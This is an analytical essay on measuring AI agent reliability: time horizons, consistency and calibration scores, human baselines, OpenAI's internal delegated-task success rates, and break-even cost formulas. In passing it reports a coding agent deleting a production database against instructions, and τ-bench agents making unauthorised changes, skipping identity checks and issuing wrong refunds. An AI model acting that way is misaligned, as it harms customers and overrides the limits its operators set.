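Llama 3.3 70B passed about 45% of these tasks overall. It failed far less often on web research, and almost always failed at software engineering. Kimi K2.5 had a similar success rate in each subject, so knowing the subject would have helped little in predicting its failures. The subject also doesn't explain why GLM-4.5 Air passed only half of its web research. It could have failed the same half of the tasks every time or, partly because the web changes, a different half on each attempt.

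Success on short tasks was a poor predictor of success on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B had success rates of 75% and 76% in the shortest band, but 55% and 34% in the longest. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest.

Despite its title, *Beyond pass@1* reports its main results as single-attempt success rates. It also introduces a "variance amplification factor", the variance of results on tasks of more than 30 minutes divided by the variance on shorter ones. The four strongest models had factors of about 2.4 to 2.6, which the paper interprets as a sign of capability. I think the factor mostly restates the average success rates, because a pass-or-fail result with success rate *p* has variance p(1 − p). GLM-4.5 Air passed 90.7% of the shorter tasks and 72.7% of the longer ones. These rates give a variance ratio of 2.35, close to the published factor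 of 2.37. A consistent agent and an inconsistent one with the same success rates would have the same ratio, so it can't distinguish them.

### Four things an average leaves out

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates consistency from the success rate, along with three other properties: robustness to small changes, predictability of failures, and safety, which it defines as how often an agent breaks its rules and how much harm that does. The four properties come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the paper measures them with twelve metrics.

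The study first appeared in February 2026. Its final version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers excluded another 24 airline tasks that had errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. For the final version, the researchers also blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including public copies online.

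An agent's consistency score on a task is (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of its attempts that pass. Out of five attempts, five passes or five failures score 1, four passes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to any mix of passes and failures. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* average between 0.55 and 0.87.

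The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, like METR's, fail largely on particular tasks, since their consistency scores are far above those of an agent equally likely to fail on any task. The agent with the highest success rate, 80%, scored 0.85, while an agent that solved every task 80% of the time would score about 0.49 on average over five attempts. Rabanser and colleagues still describe consistency as low, because agents that can solve a task often don't solve it on every attempt. The scores may also overstate the agents' consistency somewhat, because the researchers turned off random sampling in the models that allow it.

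An agent can also get a high consistency score by repeatedly failing the same tasks. The weakest agent in the tracker, with a success rate of 17%, had the fifth-highest consistency for this reason.

METR repeats a task with the same instructions each time, but in real use two people rarely word a request the same way. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments of ordinary messages. Each agent's success rate on the rewritten tasks was between 76% and 96% of its rate on the originals. Most agents coped better with failing tools and changed data formats than with rewording.

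Rewording tasks hurt agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because a misread question can send an agent into a different web search, while a customer-service request allows only a few sensible actions. The test is imperfect because rewording can also change a task's difficulty. In one published example, the original question asks about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version names Paris. Even so, an agent that passed a task six times out of six may still fail when a user words it differently.

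After each task, the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But if an agent reports 80% confidence after every task and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, yet you can't tell from its ratings which tasks it got wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues calculated how often a successful attempt had a higher confidence rating than a failed one. Chance would give 50%. The 15 agents scored between 54% and 75%, and the agent that succeeded most often scored 54%. On τ-bench, discarding the least confident results barely improved accuracy for most models, though the estimates for the strongest agents are rough because those agents failed few of the 26 tasks. A user may still be able to predict a consistent agent's failures from its past results, but these don't help if the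 agent is inconsistent, so the user then depends on signs that a particular attempt has gone wrong.

Pass/fail scoring doesn't distinguish between an agent that gives up and reports an error and one that refunds the wrong amount to a customer. For τ-bench, an AI judge read the full record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as unauthorised changes or skipped identity checks. The newest models broke fewer rules and seldom did serious harm. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models.

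Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They conclude that the score has improved only slightly over 24 months, while success rates have climbed. On GAIA, the score hardly improved. In the tracker, success rates range from 17% to 80%, and reliability scores only from 0.69 to 0.87.

That comparison may exaggerate the lag. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and even the weakest models were already close to its maximum, which limited how much the total could rise. A weak agent also gets credit for failing consistently. The six agents with the highest success rates also have the six highest reliability scores, so the two improve together. The separate measures are more informative than the total, and they show clear progress in calibration and rule-following but much less in consistency and in recognising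 failed work.

The overall score deliberately excludes safety, because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, that would count as one failed attempt, the same as a program with a missing feature.

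## How reliable are people on tasks of the same length?

Skilled people fail long tasks too, so an agent that misses an 80% or 99% threshold may still do as well as the person it would replace. METR's data seem to support this. When Kwa and colleagues drew a success curve for METR's human testers the same way they did for agents, the testers' 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, puts it at 98 minutes and calculates a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks from the same curve. Those two numbers determine the slope, so the human curve can go through the same formula as the agents' curves. The agents' figures below come from METR's first measurements:

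| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's testers | 98 minutes | about 8 minutes | about 1 second | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | about 30 seconds | about 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | about 7 seconds | about 33% |

Taken literally, the table means that a 99% threshold would disqualify people from any task longer than about a second, although the extrapolation to 99% is as doubtful for people as it is for agents. In their actual attempts, the testers also failed often at longer tasks. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the single-step tasks, which take seconds, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. An Epoch AI essay puts their success rate at nearly 100% on four-second tasks and about 50% on one-hour tasks. On many of the longest tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

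### Why the testers' results say little about employees

METR believes these rates are too low, partly because its pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early. Rein told Filan that other failures happened because METR had given the task to someone who had never used an essential tool, the test environment broke, or people got bored. METR also asked testers to finish as quickly as possible, whereas careful people slow down when mistakes matter. Testers could be paid for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues would have expected a horizon of around eight hours.

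Knowing the project affects success as well as speed. One real request from METR's own software team was to add a missing reweighting step to a statistical routine. A maintainer finished it in 20 minutes and the result needed no changes, while a contractor took 113 minutes and produced work that needed corrections before it could go into the software.

Other features of the data make people look more reliable. METR dropped five of its original 71 single-step tasks because more than one tester had failed them. On single-step tasks that asked for a typed answer, testers could keep trying until they got it right or chose to skip, so the 95% success rate includes some successes on second and third tries.

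The pass mark for the RE-Bench research problems is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on them. Roughly half of such people will score below the average, whether the problem is easy or hard, so a human success rate near 50% at eight hours is partly a result of how the pass mark was set.

The testers' curve therefore describes contractors who worked fast on unfamiliar problems and often had a financial reason to stop. Employees who know the work would probably do much better on the long tasks, but METR's data can't show how much better.

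### The point where the curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining an agent's time horizon as the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as METR's testers, rather than by a fixed success rate. This is the task length at which the agent's success-rate curve crosses the testers' curve. For GPT-5, that length is about four and a half hours, with its curve above the testers' on shorter tasks and below on longer ones.

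The post's main argument is that nobody has shown that people could meet a fixed threshold on very long tasks. METR's tasks get harder as they get longer, so a month-long task on the same trend might resemble proving a difficult theorem more than a month of routine programming. The human curve predicts 3% success on month-long tasks, so 50% or 80% success is a strange requirement for calling an agent human-level. An agent could succeed more often than people at every task length and still have a finite 50% horizon.

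That 3% is weak evidence, however. It is based on a month of 720 working hours, and with METR's usual 167 the same curve gives about 7%. More importantly, it is extrapolated from people working alone on tasks of at most about a day to month-long projects, which would usually involve colleagues and feedback.

The crossing point doubled every 1.9 months up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. To see why, write *h* and β for the agent's 50% horizon and slope, and *H* and *B* for the testers'. At the crossing point the two odds of failure are equal, so (t/h)^β = (t/H)^B, and

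t = h × (h/H)^(B/(β − B))

The testers' slope is about 0.55, in the same units as the agents' slopes. GPT-5's slope is about 0.81, so the exponent B/(β − B) is about 2. GPT-5's 50% horizon, about 137 minutes, is 1.4 times the testers', so the crossing point is about 137 × 1.4², or roughly 270 minutes.

Because *h* appears twice in the formula, the crossing point grows much faster than the 50% horizon. If an agent's slope stays at 0.86, which corresponds to the usual horizon ratio of five, each doubling of its 50% horizon multiplies the crossing point by almost seven. When the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, the crossing point therefore doubles about every 2.5 months. Most of the apparent acceleration to 1.9 months comes from how the two curves meet, and is not separate evidence that agents are improving faster than METR estimates.

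### From 36 minutes to 444 billion

The crossing point was 444 billion minutes (more than 800,000 years) for Claude Opus 4.5 and 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released the same month.

Opus 4.5 had a slope of about 0.58, very close to the testers' 0.55. Nearly parallel curves cross only at very long task lengths, and a tiny change in either curve moves the crossing point a lot. In the formula, β − B is about 0.03, so the exponent is between 19 and 20. If Opus 4.5 had kept the same 50% horizon, the curves would have crossed at about 50 years with a slope of 0.60, about 240 hours with a slope of 0.70, and 32 hours with a horizon ratio of five. If its slope had been slightly below the testers', its curve would have stayed above theirs on all long tasks.

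METR doesn't know the slopes anywhere near that precisely. The March 2026 correction to METR's fitting procedure raised the slope implied by Opus 4.6's two published horizons from about 0.53 to 0.59. That change is twice as large as the difference between Opus 4.5's slope and the testers'. The human curve presumably needs the same correction, so correcting both could widen, narrow or reverse the difference.

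The post warns against taking the 444 billion figure seriously, partly because both curves predict only about one success in 200,000 attempts at the point where they cross.

An agent can look closer to human reliability because it has become less reliable on short tasks. Opus 4.5's curve was flat partly because the model failed a few very easy tasks, and a flatter curve raises the score by moving the crossing point further out.

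To test how much motivation matters, the post assumes that people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. This lowers Opus 4.5's crossing point to 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4. The change is larger than "about twice as well" suggests, because it raises the human 50% horizon from 98 minutes to 16 hours. But it leaves success on one-minute tasks at about 92%, and more motivated people would probably do better on those too. If they passed 97% of one-minute tasks and half of 16-hour tasks, their curve would be above Opus 4.5's at every length from one minute up.

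The post focuses more on when AI models will overtake people on tasks of all lengths. It projects September 2026 using METR's testers as the human baseline, December 2026 if people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 if they succeed on 80%. These dates are close together because all three projections use a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The post favors a hyperbola over steady exponential growth on statistical grounds, but notes that the result depends heavily on which of the few available models are included. Extrapolating the slopes alone gives around 2029.

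### Why people's success falls more slowly

Most agents become less reliable relative to people as tasks get longer, because the Weibull curve that Hamilton (2026) fitted for people is flatter than those for leading models. Suppose a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of four hours, with Weibull shape parameters of 0.37 for the person and 0.6 for the agent, the low end of Hamilton's range for leading models. On 16-hour tasks, the person should succeed 31% of the time and the agent 20%. On tasks shorter than four hours, the agent should be more reliable, and its 80% horizon is 36 minutes compared with the person's 11.

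Hamilton suggests that people are better than models at correcting their errors, so that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but their curves were no flatter than those of smaller models. When Hamilton added Opus 4.5, its overall failure rate was similar to people's, but its curve was still steeper. In METR's logistic fit, by contrast, the two slopes nearly match. Since the two types of curve fit about equally well, these results don't show whether Opus 4.5 has caught up with people on long tasks.

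The error-correction explanation is also uncertain, because the human curve combines people of different ability. Ord noted that the testers succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half and still more than 20% at 12 hours, whereas a constant hazard rate would predict about 6%. Either better error correction or a mix of strong and weak testers could explain the difference. If half the testers had a half-life of 27 minutes and the other half had one of ten hours, the group would succeed 50% of the time at an hour and a half and 22% at 12 hours, even if no one's risk of failure fell during a task. An employer would try to hire from the stronger half, whose 50% horizon is more than six times the group's.

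### Human comparison or fixed threshold?

A company that wants to know whether an agent could replace a worker should compare the agent with people who do that job, on the same tasks and with the same scoring. METR's testers are a poor substitute for those people. Comparing success rates at one task length works better than estimating the crossing point, which is too unstable to be useful with the current data. Raising Opus 4.5's slope from 0.58 to 0.70 cuts its crossing point from 7.4 billion hours to 240 hours, but lowers its predicted success on 16-hour tasks only from 33% to 30%.

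A fixed threshold makes more sense for a process that can tolerate only a certain number of errors. A wrong payment costs the same whether a person or an agent makes it, and a company can't tolerate more of them just because people also make mistakes. If people working alone can't meet the limit, the company needs to check their work as well.

The objection to strict thresholds is therefore right that a short 80% horizon doesn't show that an agent is worse than people, and that a long wait until that horizon reaches a month doesn't show that human-level agents are equally far away. But the 80% horizon doesn't understate how often the agent fails, which is what matters for a process with a fixed limit on failures.

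Two workers with the same success rate can also leave very different amounts of work for others. People often notice when something has gone wrong, tell someone and fix it, and when a person gives up and says so, there is no wrong answer for anyone else to find. A pass-or-fail score doesn't record these differences. Agents sometimes give up too. METR's researchers read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and attributed half of the failures to abandoning the task too early.

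METR's reviewers used a finer scale than pass or fail for the requests from its own software team. On the reweighting request, the contractor scored 0.25 out of 1, which meant the work needed only minor changes before the team could use it. In a normal job, a reviewer would send it back and the contractor would make the changes. Three AI models made 15 attempts in total at the same request and scored zero every time, which meant the work was wrong and needed fundamental restructuring. A pass-or-fail score would have recorded the contractor's attempt as a failure too.

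## How long are the tasks that agents complete in real work?

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, without help from the researchers who assigned them. OpenAI estimated these rates from its staff's everyday work, and they imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Seven months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's task suite.

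### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers January to July. For researchers' sessions with coding agents, an AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and labelled whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome, and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

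Success rates generally rose over those months across several bands of task length. But in the final six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting only unassisted successes would have cut the success rate for tasks of that length by more than half.

The sequel, which came out in November under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), does count only unassisted successes:

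| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had also updated its method by then, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so these figures aren't directly comparable with September's. If help had still contributed to half of the long successes in October, agents would have finished about 70% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks with some help. That is probably too high, since agents that succeed alone more often should need less help, but it shows how much the success rate depends on whether assisted work counts.

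The unassisted rate is in one way a harder test than METR's, because METR writes its instructions to be complete, whereas a colleague's request often leaves something out. If the agent asks a sensible question, the session may not count as an unassisted success, because the classifier may treat the answer as an intervention. The rate also depends on how closely people watch their agents. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak. Someone running four agents has less time to correct each one, so a session that would have been an assisted success can become either an unassisted success or a failure.

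Other features of the method could make the agents look better than they are. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. A classifier applied to the session may miss a mistake that someone finds a week later.

Leaving out uncertain cases could push the success rate up or down, because a session may end without a clear outcome either when the researcher gives up or when they take a good result and close the window. If the classifier could not decide 20 out of 100 tasks and counted 46% of the other 80 as successes, the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

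Anthropic's best-known figure for its own research is that Claude "led" 26% of all the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index weights tasks by human working time. OpenAI's 46% covers only the tasks its researchers chose to delegate and allows no help, so the two percentages don't show which company's agents are better.

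### From 79% to 25%, depending on the work

OpenAI also broke down unassisted success by kind of work. EconoTimes gives the period for the highest and lowest rates as 1 August to 18 October, so they are not figures for October alone. TechRadar adds rates for three broad categories over the same months, and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds two more for specific tasks:

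| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

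The broad categories may contain some of the specific tasks. Part of the spread may also come from differences in task length, if writing serving code takes longer than answering a question.

Even so, the spread is too wide for one horizon to describe all of this work. Watching a training run for problems can take a person hours without being difficult, so an agent might reach 80% on monitoring jobs that last most of a day, but it might not reach 80% on serving code tasks of any useful length. A manager who knew only the average for two-to-four-hour tasks would underestimate the agent on monitoring and greatly overestimate it on serving code.

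Some evidence for the high rate on technical questions doesn't depend on the classifier. OpenAI found that researchers were posting fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and it knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over those requests. Attendance at several teams' troubleshooting office hours also fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers could have turned to agents for other reasons, such as speed, but they would probably have gone back to their colleagues if the agents' answers had usually been wrong.

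### Nine minutes at Google, 16 at OpenAI

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers a single period, so it shows no trend. In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses both companies' data to estimate 80% horizons for real work of about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

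Naam's benchmark-based estimates are roughly six hours for Google, 41 times longer than the real-work horizon there, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast AI progress, overshoots by a factor of more than 100. He concludes that the well-known charts badly misrepresent what agents can do at work.

The benchmark horizons in this comparison are estimates. METR's longest 80% horizon is about three hours, for Mythos Preview. Naam extrapolates beyond that using a rule of thumb that links horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. If the rule overestimates the newest models' horizons by the equivalent of five points, both gaps halve. Using METR's three hours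 instead, the gaps would be about 20 times for Google and 11 times for OpenAI, although Mythos Preview is neither company's model.

The real-work side has problems of its own.

OpenAI groups tasks into bands of estimated human time, so a figure as exact as 16 minutes has to come from interpolation. The interpolated figure depends on the time scale used. Suppose agents succeeded on 85% of tasks in a band from five to 15 minutes, and 70% in a band from 15 minutes to an hour. A straight line between the bands' midpoints crosses 80% at 19 minutes on a linear scale and at 13 minutes on a logarithmic one.

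The two bands in OpenAI's November summary show how much more fragile the 80% horizon is than the 50% horizon. If each band counts as one task length, at its geometric midpoint, the bands stand for tasks of about two hours 50 minutes and five hours 40 minutes. METR's logistic formula then gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | about 51 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
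| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last figure matches Naam's largely by chance, because it isn't adjusted for bad requests and relies on extending the curve far below two hours. If success on the longer October tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under ten minutes. Across that range, the 50% horizon would stay between two hours six minutes and two hours 19 minutes.

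Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied. The table supports this only weakly. It shows the 50% horizon more than doubling and the 80% horizon hardly moving, but a change of one percentage point in the March figure for longer tasks would put that month's 80% horizon anywhere from nine to 17 minutes. The table is good evidence only for the rise in the 50% horizon.

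If 10% of requests at every length were impossible to fulfil, an agent that completed 80% of the others would have an overall success rate of 72%. The October curve shows 72% success at about 32 minutes, so the adjusted 80% horizon would be twice the unadjusted one. If 5% were impossible, the horizon would be about 23 minutes. A small change in the estimated share of impossible requests therefore changes the horizon a lot, but by far less than a factor of 33.

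Whether to make the adjustment depends on the purpose. A comparison with METR's figures should leave out hopeless requests at OpenAI, because METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite. A manager planning work should include them, because people will keep writing unclear requests and somebody will have to deal with the results.

The classifier's estimates of human time will often be wrong, and these errors make the 80% horizon look shorter than it is. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has a true 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If half of the tasks at each estimated length really take three times as long, and the other half a third as long, its 80% horizon will appear to be 21 minutes, while its 50% horizon won't change. Errors of that size are realistic, since METR's own timings and estimates are often off by a factor of three or four, but they explain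 only a small part of the gap.

Researchers may give agents harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the improvement in the average success rate. For example, if agents had previously succeeded at 70% of monitoring tasks and 15% of serving-code tasks, and researchers had assigned equal numbers of each, the average would have been about 43%. If agents then improved to the current 79% and 25%, but only a quarter of the tasks were now monitoring, the average would fall to about 39% even though agents had improved at both.

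The mix could also have shifted toward work that agents do well. In its September report, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, but also using agents notably more for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work that agents do best. Use grew in every category, so these increases don't show which way the mix moved. OpenAI warns that the rise from March to October doesn't separate the effect of capability from other causes, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of it. These uncertainties weaken the case for rapid improvement and Naam's case for slow improvement about equally.

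**Insiders and outsiders.** The largest correction concerns whose time the estimate represents. METR times outsiders, who took between five and 18 times as long as maintainers on the requests from METR's own software team. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of OpenAI's own researchers would need, its 16 minutes could correspond to anything from 80 minutes to nearly five hours on METR's scale. Naam acknowledges this problem and cites a difference of up to ten times. The remaining gap depends heavily on the ratio:

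| An outsider takes | Remaining gap at OpenAI | Remaining gap at Google |
|---|---|---|
| As long as an insider | 33 times | 41 times |
| 5 times as long | about 7 times | about 8 times |
| 10 times as long | about 3 times | about 4 times |
| 18 times as long | about 2 times | about 2 times |

The tasks in METR's suite require less background knowledge than those requests did, so five is more plausible than 18. OpenAI describes its estimate only as the time a human would take. If the classifier estimates the time an outsider would take, no correction is needed.

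A gap of about sevenfold would be less surprising than a 33-fold one. In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues argued that their forecast of agents doing days or weeks of software work within a decade would hold even if their absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. But OpenAI's researchers mostly do software engineering and machine learning, which METR's suite covers, so differences in subject can't explain much of the gap.

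Naam is therefore right that real work has a much shorter 80% horizon than a simple reading of the benchmarks suggests, but his 33 and 41 are too uncertain to use as conversion factors. A reasonable guess is that these agents complete an average delegated task 80% of the time when it would take someone who knows the project tens of minutes.

### What benchmark tasks leave out

If the gap doesn't come only from how people measure time, some of it must come from the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are so unlike real work that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether agents will replace people. Much of his evidence comes from the list of differences in METR's original paper. Besides being scorable by a program and forgiving of mistakes, METR's tasks seldom require the agent to save a limited resource, never involve coordinating or competing with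 other agents, and usually take place in an environment that changes only when the agent changes it.

Work at an AI company often has all the features that these tasks lack. Launching a large training run, for example, means using expensive hardware that other people also want, in a system that colleagues are changing at the same time. A mistake can waste the whole run. Agents at OpenAI launched such runs without help 35% of the time. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring runs, which requires few decisions with consequences. This difference is what one would expect if Witkin is right about which features matter, but OpenAI hasn't shown that those features explain it.

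Kwa and colleagues at METR scored all their tasks of a minute or more on 16 "messiness" factors, which are ways that real work tends to be harder than a benchmark. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks this should have been the headline result.

The 30% is out of date as a measure of ability, because the newest models in that paper were from early 2025. It also doesn't isolate the effect of messiness, because if the messier tasks were also longer, models would have failed more of them anyway. A fair test would compare messy and tidy tasks of the same length. The result does show that a success rate averaged over METR's suite depends on how many messy tasks METR included.

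Witkin also objects that models may have seen the answers. About 34% of the HCAST tasks, which make up most of the suite's tasks longer than one minute, have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. But most models' 50% horizons barely changed when METR left out the public tasks, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of the general gap between benchmarks and work, though they could matter for particular models.

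His strongest criticism concerns the human times. METR recruited most of its testers through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so a tester who worked slowly earned more. If this made the human times too long, every horizon is too long as well.

METR's bonuses partly offset the incentive to work slowly. Everyone who succeeded at a task got a bonus of half the hourly rate for the average time on that task, and the fastest got another bonus at the full rate for that time. For a tester on $100 an hour, being fastest on a task that took two hours on average was worth $200. With three testers per task, an average tester had about a one-in-three chance of winning that bonus, which made it worth $67, less than the $100 paid for another hour of slow work. But stalling gained a tester nothing if there was another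 paid task to start, and some testers did give up early to move on, so it isn't clear that the recorded times are too long overall.

Witkin's objections to the human times make the benchmark horizons doubtful, but they don't affect OpenAI's success rates, which don't use METR's testers. OpenAI's data therefore give a separate reason to expect shorter horizons at work.

### Passing the tests and passing review

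Automated tests can check whether code works, but not whether a project's maintainers would accept it. METR compared test results with maintainers' reviews of the same code, using pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix faults in real software projects. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the maintainers rejected half of the pull requests that had passed the benchmark's tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

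If maintainers reject half of the work that passes the tests, an agent that passes on 80% of tasks would have only 40% of its work accepted. If they rejected half at every task length, no agent could have a 50% horizon under human review, because even an agent that passed every test would have only half its work accepted. Maintainers probably accept a larger share of very short fixes, which have less code to object to.

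Rejected work can still be useful, since maintainers often ask for changes and an agent may be able to make them. Code written by people has to meet the same standard. The contractor who worked on METR's reweighting request also produced code that needed corrections before the team could use it. To find out how far agents fall short of people, reviewers would have to judge code from both without knowing who wrote it.

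The stricter standard matters more for code that people will keep using. A researcher who wants a quick plot or a throwaway experiment needs a correct result and may never look at the code again. Code for serving models has to run for months, and other people have to be able to change it. That may be another reason agents did so badly on serving code, if the evidence OpenAI's classifier used included whether colleagues had accepted the work.

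Errors can also survive a first check in work that looks unusually easy to verify. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others the same day and made further corrections later in the month. Anyone counting completed manuscripts on the day of release would have counted the three as successes.

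### Work that depends on judgment

Some research work, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, has no agreed test. Those are the two tasks on which Kinniment and colleagues found models weak. Designing evaluations is particularly relevant to AI research because it requires deciding what is worth measuring, and a program can't easily check that decision.

Newsroom America links the models' weakness on open-ended tasks to how developers train them. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can confirm success. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to appear. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied agent reliability, welcomed the more creative evaluations and said the weakness didn't surprise him.

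Two tasks can't show how well models exercise judgment in general. METR's employees also judged the evaluations by their own needs, and because none of the designs were usable, the result doesn't show how close the models came to producing a usable one.

However, OpenAI researchers' accounts of their own agents are consistent with this. In interviews, they criticised the agents' research judgment, complained of "AI slop", and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, post-training and safety staff still credited people with all the main ideas, but some who worked on pretraining said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher still felt better than the agents at picking promising ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

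The success rates also mostly don't measure judgment. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Researchers did that work themselves, so it didn't affect the 46%. That figure covers well-defined pieces of research that somebody had already decided were worth doing, so it isn't the share of a researcher's two-to-four-hour tasks that an agent could take over.

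OpenAI's researchers value these agents highly, even though the agents failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. When asked separately about computing power, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's supply. These choices were hypothetical, but the median researcher was also using $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

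## What success rate does a job require?

The success rate a job requires depends mostly on how likely somebody is to catch a failure and how much damage a missed one does. An agent that fails half the time can therefore pay for itself in one job, while an agent that succeeds 95% of the time can cost more than it saves in another.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose a company can pay a person *H* to do a task correctly, or give the task to an agent. The agent's attempt costs *a*, and checking the result costs *c*. If the agent fails, the check catches the error with probability *d*, and a person then redoes the task at cost *H*. Otherwise the error gets through and causes a loss of *L*. With a success rate of *p*, the average cost of delegating is

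a + c + (1 − p) × (dH + (1 − d)L)

Delegating is cheaper than paying a person when this is less than *H*, which means

p > 1 − (H − a − c) / (dH + (1 − d)L)

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. The fraction's numerator is what the company saves when the agent succeeds, and its denominator is the average cost of a failure beyond the cost of the attempt and the check.

Take a task that costs $400 when a person does it, $20 for the agent's attempt and $60 for the check. Each success saves $320. If the check catches every error, a failure costs $400 and the break-even rate is 20%. If it catches half and a missed error costs $10,000, the average failure costs $5,200 and the break-even rate is about 94%. These amounts are only an illustration, but they show how much the answer depends on the check:

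| Errors caught | Missed error costs $1,000 | Missed error costs $10,000 | Missed error costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 99% | 21% | 35% | 77% |
| 90% | 30% | 76% | 97% |
| Half | 54% | 94% | 99.4% |
| None (no check, so *c* = 0) | 62% | 96% | 99.6% |

OpenAI's agents have a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks. At that rate, delegating the $400 task would cost an average of $296 if the check caught every error, or nearly $2,900 if it caught half of them and each missed error cost $10,000.

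If nobody checks the work and the agent costs almost nothing, the formula simplifies to a tolerable failure rate of about *H*/*L*, the cost of the work divided by the loss from an error.

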